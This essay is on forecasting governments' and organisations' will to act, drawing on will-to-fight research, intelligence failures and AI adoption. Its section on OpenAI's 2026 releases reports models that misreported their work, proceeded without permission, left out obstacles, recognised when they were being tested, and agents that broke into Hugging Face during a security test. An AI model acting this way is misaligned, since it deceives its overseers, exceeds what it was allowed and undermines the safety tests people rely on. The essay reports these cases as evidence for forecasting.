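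RAND says it is impossible to calculate will or predict the outcomes of wars, and offers the model as an aid to structured discussion. The model leaves out a government's willingness to start a war. This limits its use for AI, because forecasters often need to predict a first decision to deploy or permit a system, before they can observe any sacrifices.

The procedure is still worth using. A forecaster could rate a hospital's commitment to an AI program when the hospital buys it, after the program's first serious mistake, and a year later. The second rating is probably the most informative, since enthusiasm at purchase is weak evidence of what the board will do after the program misses a tumour.

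### Secrets and mysteries

In 2022 Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, set up a working group to find better ways of assessing will to fight. James Clapper, who held the same post under Barack Obama, worked with the group and said it was not having much success, according to the Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight*. Clapper distinguishes secrets, which an intelligence agency could discover, from mysteries, which nobody can know. He considers will to fight a mystery and wants agencies to attach heavy warnings to any estimate of it.

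By Clapper's own definition, though, part of what the United States missed in Afghanistan was a secret. The Taliban had made deals with local forces, and American agencies did not know how many because the troop withdrawal had left them with few sources near the front. An analyst who knew about those deals could have predicted many of the surrenders without judging anyone's courage. How soldiers without a deal would behave once their neighbours gave up was much closer to a mystery.

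Forecasts of will can also affect the outcome they predict. The Washington Examiner reports that officials hesitated to send Ukraine advanced weapons because they expected Russia to capture the weapons. If Ukraine had then fallen for lack of weapons, the forecast would have looked accurate. A health ministry that expects hospitals to reject an AI system may cut the money for training, and the hospitals may then reject the system because their staff don't know how to use it. A forecaster should therefore state how much outside support she assumes.

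White (2024), in *Blind Spots*, blames institutions more than methods. RAND's tools existed before the errors about Kabul and Kyiv but did not prevent them. White cites Ben Connable, who also criticised the Vietnam counts, as observing that the US military paid for new methods but resisted a focused study of will in Afghanistan. Intelligence agencies mostly answer the questions that officials and commanders ask, and those questions were about weapons and leaders. Aid programmes reported how many soldiers they had trained, which measured the programmes' activity but not the soldiers' willingness to fight.

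White wants agencies to study foreign armies and populations for years before any official asks, and to work more closely with policymakers. Some fear that this closer work would politicise intelligence. His explanation for the neglect is convincing, but it does not resolve Clapper's doubt. If the military never seriously applied the new methods to Afghanistan, the failure there is not evidence either way about whether they would have worked.

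Asking people directly about their will has a poor record too. In RAND's *The Will to Fight, Lessons from Ukraine* (2022), Brian Jenkins recalls that some RAND analysts interviewed Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and overestimated how much American air power had damaged morale. Defectors had already given up, so they were a poor guide to the fighters who had not. A hospital that surveys only the doctors who volunteered to test a new program will overestimate willingness to use it, because its sample leaves out most of the people likely to resist.

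### Signs that analysts can see before a war

An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, by the army analyst Josh Cheatham, accepts that nobody can observe will directly before a war. It proposes collecting facts that research has linked to how armies fight, and draws three sets of questions from that research:

- From Stephen Biddle, whether junior officers may act on their own initiative, and whether they practise doing so in realistic exercises against a determined opponent.
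- From Caitlin Talmadge, whether officers win promotion for competence or for loyalty. A ruler who fears a coup may hold back his best commanders.
- From Jason Lyall, how the state treats its ethnic groups and whether all of them may serve in combat units. Armies of states that repress some groups in peacetime tend to suffer more desertions in war.

All three turn a vague question about morale into one that an intelligence collector can investigate. But an analyst still has to decide how much each answer should change the forecast. Bills (2026) says in *The Will to Fight* that there is still no effective quantitative method for analysing a force's willingness to fight. The article describes one scale that places countries by how threatened their people feel and how willing they are to organise resistance, but it has no formal weights for its components.

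Bills's account of Egypt shows how analysts can have the right facts and still be surprised. After Israel defeated it in 1967, Egypt discussed its mistakes openly and trained its ground troops almost continuously. Israeli leaders knew about the reforms and the improved morale, but they saw little reason to change because the last war had gone largely to plan. The Egyptian army's discipline surprised them in 1973. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down beforehand which observations would change her estimate and by how much.

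Bills also argues that training makes an army able to fight but doesn't give it a reason to. France sent well-trained troops to Vietnam in the 1950s with poorly defined aims, and lost. Similarly, a large budget for training staff to use an AI system shows that they will be able to use it, but not whether they want to. Ability is only part of what Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory requires.

### OpenAI's releases in 2026

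AI companies' release decisions test forecasts of willingness to deploy sooner than wars do. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 7 August it slowed the release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

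The delay was short. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days later, on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It also restricted access to Astra's strongest security tools (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

A yes-or-no question about whether OpenAI would "release" Astra by 5 September would have been hard to settle. It would have been better to ask separately about release to selected organisations, to ordinary subscribers, and with every security tool switched on. A forecaster might give these probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10%. If she considered only the model's abilities, she would have little reason to give different answers.

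The next decision was harder to foresee. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model could handle more complex work without help, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that it had overcome its predecessors' "laziness". OpenAI's annual developer conference, an obvious place to promote it, was a day away, and Anthropic was launching a competing model.

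OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

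OpenAI's October plan was a dated forecast made by the people with the most information and the most control over the outcome, and it was wrong. Outsiders had some warning, because OpenAI had already delayed one model and had just paused training of its most capable systems again, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed a call to slow down. But the base rate was low, since Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

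A forecaster can combine a base rate with such signs by multiplying odds:

new odds = old odds × (how common the sign is before a cancellation / how common it is before a release).

Suppose developers cancel one planned release in 50 for safety reasons, so the odds of cancellation are 1 to 49. If a recent training pause is ten times as common before a cancellation as before a release, the odds rise to 10 to 49, or a 17% chance. If a chief executive's call for a slowdown is three times as common before a cancellation, the odds rise again to 30 to 49, or 38%.

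The second step is valid only if the call adds information beyond what the pause already provided. If both were reactions to the same security incidents, the call may add nothing, and the estimate should stay near 17%. These figures are invented, but they show how an outsider could have taken every public sign seriously and still expected the October release. The decisive evidence was the test results, which were a secret in Clapper's sense because OpenAI's safety staff could have known the answer when outsiders could only guess.

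### What the cancellation changed

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. A forecast of a better Astra by the end of the year would have been right, but a forecast of GPT-6.1 by the end of October would have been wrong. The company's caution mattered a great deal for the October forecast but very little for the long-run capability trend. Counting from 1 October, the wait was 47 days, and at its recent rate of 14 points a year the ECI would rise by less than two points in that time.

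Waiting left OpenAI behind its rivals. In the mid-November comparison in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026), the old Astra scored about 57 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model performance, compared with 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. By RAND's first measure, accepting that gap was a sacrifice and therefore a sign of will. But releasing a model that deceived its users would also have hurt the company, especially since it already faced a lawsuit. The decision to wait could reflect principle, fear of liability or both, and the difference matters if the legal pressure eases.

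The November release makes it hard to infer a fixed rule from the cancellation, such as that OpenAI will not release a model that reports on its work less honestly than the last one. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Jain had said that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests but did not publicly identify them, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI changed its standard or GPT-6.1's failures were larger.

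Published commitments can't safely stand in for a known standard. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, did stop work. A promise about a future model is easy to keep until the model exists and competitors are catching up, so a forecaster should give more weight to what a company did the last time caution put it at a disadvantage.

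### What governments decided

Capability trends are an even weaker guide to government decisions, because politicians can use the same advance to justify opposite policies. A politician impressed by a new model may want stricter rules for it, or fewer rules so that domestic companies can keep up. Government decisions in 2026 went in several directions.

The European Union postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems, so a forecast that relied on the original date in the law would have been wrong. A forecaster should assign a probability even to a legislated date, as with a company's launch plan, starting from how often comparable rules have taken effect on time. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, which could affect capability by limiting where companies can add computing power. The White House accord on AI is voluntary, so signing it commits a company to much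 less than a law with penalties would.

Lawsuits and hearings are also easy to overrate as signs of political will. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for the week of the GPT-6.1 cancellation. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Filing a motion or holding a hearing shows that a politician cares about an issue, but it is usually far easier than imposing a restriction and defending it against the companies affected.

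### Few scored forecasts

Very few forecasts of AI regulation or release decisions have been scored. The closest to a track record is three questions in the AI Digest survey about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, on which the forecasters did slightly worse than someone who always answered 50%. Even those questions were about how a company would describe its models, which is easier to predict from the models' capabilities than whether the company will sell them.

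Three questions cannot show whether anyone has skill. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to events that really do happen 70% of the time. Her expected Brier score is 0.21, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time, an average advantage of 0.04. The advantage on a single question varies with a standard deviation of about 0.18. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

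(2.8 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 165

independent questions. Major AI laws and cancelled releases are too rare to supply that many soon. Smaller decisions, such as whether a named hospital will sign a contract by March, could supply them within a year or two.

Prediction markets are producing more data. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that there are many more opportunities to bet on events such as model releases, and that companies are struggling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Such bets could make prices more accurate. If someone who had seen the GPT-6.1 test results had bet against an October release, the price would have moved towards the right answer.

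If a market were accurate because some traders already knew a company's decision, its record would be weak evidence of whether outsiders can judge the company's will. Its prices would probably be inaccurate six months ahead, before there was a decision to know about. Researchers should therefore score prices from several fixed dates before each decision, and give little weight to those from the last few days.

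### Signs to record before a decision

Forecasters can adapt the West Point approach to organisations that are considering AI. A hospital or ministry leaves records as it moves towards using a system, and forecasters can date these records and check them later. The most useful records show that somebody has already given something up for the system.

| Sign | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
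| Budget line | Money spent on training staff and checking the system's work | An announced total for "AI" |
| Procurement rules | A contract that allows use on real cases | Permission to run a trial |
| Responsible official | A named person who can approve or stop the project | A committee that gives advice |
| Liability terms | A signed agreement on who pays for mistakes | A promise to settle the matter later |

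The West Point questions also have counterparts in AI adoption. A forecaster could ask whether a hospital has tried the program on a busy night with doctors who dislike it, just as one might ask whether an army trains against a determined opponent. To adapt Talmadge's question about promotions, the forecaster could ask what happened to the last manager whose software project failed. If he lost his job, his successor will probably avoid taking responsibility for an AI system, however good its test results.

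Past cases can show how much weight a sign deserves. Suppose 30% of hospital AI projects reach daily use within a year. Three quarters of those projects had a named official in charge from the start, compared with one quarter of the projects that failed. For a new project that has such an official, the chance of daily use is

(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 56%.

The forecaster should record signs of political will, such as an official with real authority over the project, before she knows the outcome. After a project fails, it is easy to decide that the official never had that authority.

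### When the signs become targets

A sign that predicts well will attract attention, and Campbell's law will then apply to it as it does to benchmarks. Suppose a ministry learns that successful projects have a named official and makes one a condition of funding. Hospitals with no real interest in AI will name somebody to get the money. If the share of failing projects with a named official rises from 25% to 60% and nothing else changes, a project with a named official has only a 35% chance of reaching daily use. A forecaster still using the 25% figure would estimate 56% and be too optimistic about every hospital that had named an official.

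Signs from AI companies can weaken in the same way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, says that every model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and that the company's new requirements slow releases. Counting the reviews would measure activity, like counting the Afghan soldiers who had completed training. Counting the models they delay is better, but a low count could mean either that the reviewers are lenient or that developers fix problems before the review.

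The tests behind these decisions may also become less reliable. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass a review it would have failed under realistic tests. A company would then hold back fewer dangerous models even if it were as willing to do so as before, and anyone who judged its willingness by the number of cancellations would wrongly conclude that it had become less cautious.

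Forecasters can reduce the risk of being misled by preferring signs that are expensive to fake. A hospital can name an official in an afternoon, but it will not pay 50 nurses to spend a week learning a program it intends to ignore. Forecasters can also recalculate every year how common each sign is among successes and failures, and drop any sign that is nearly as common among failures.
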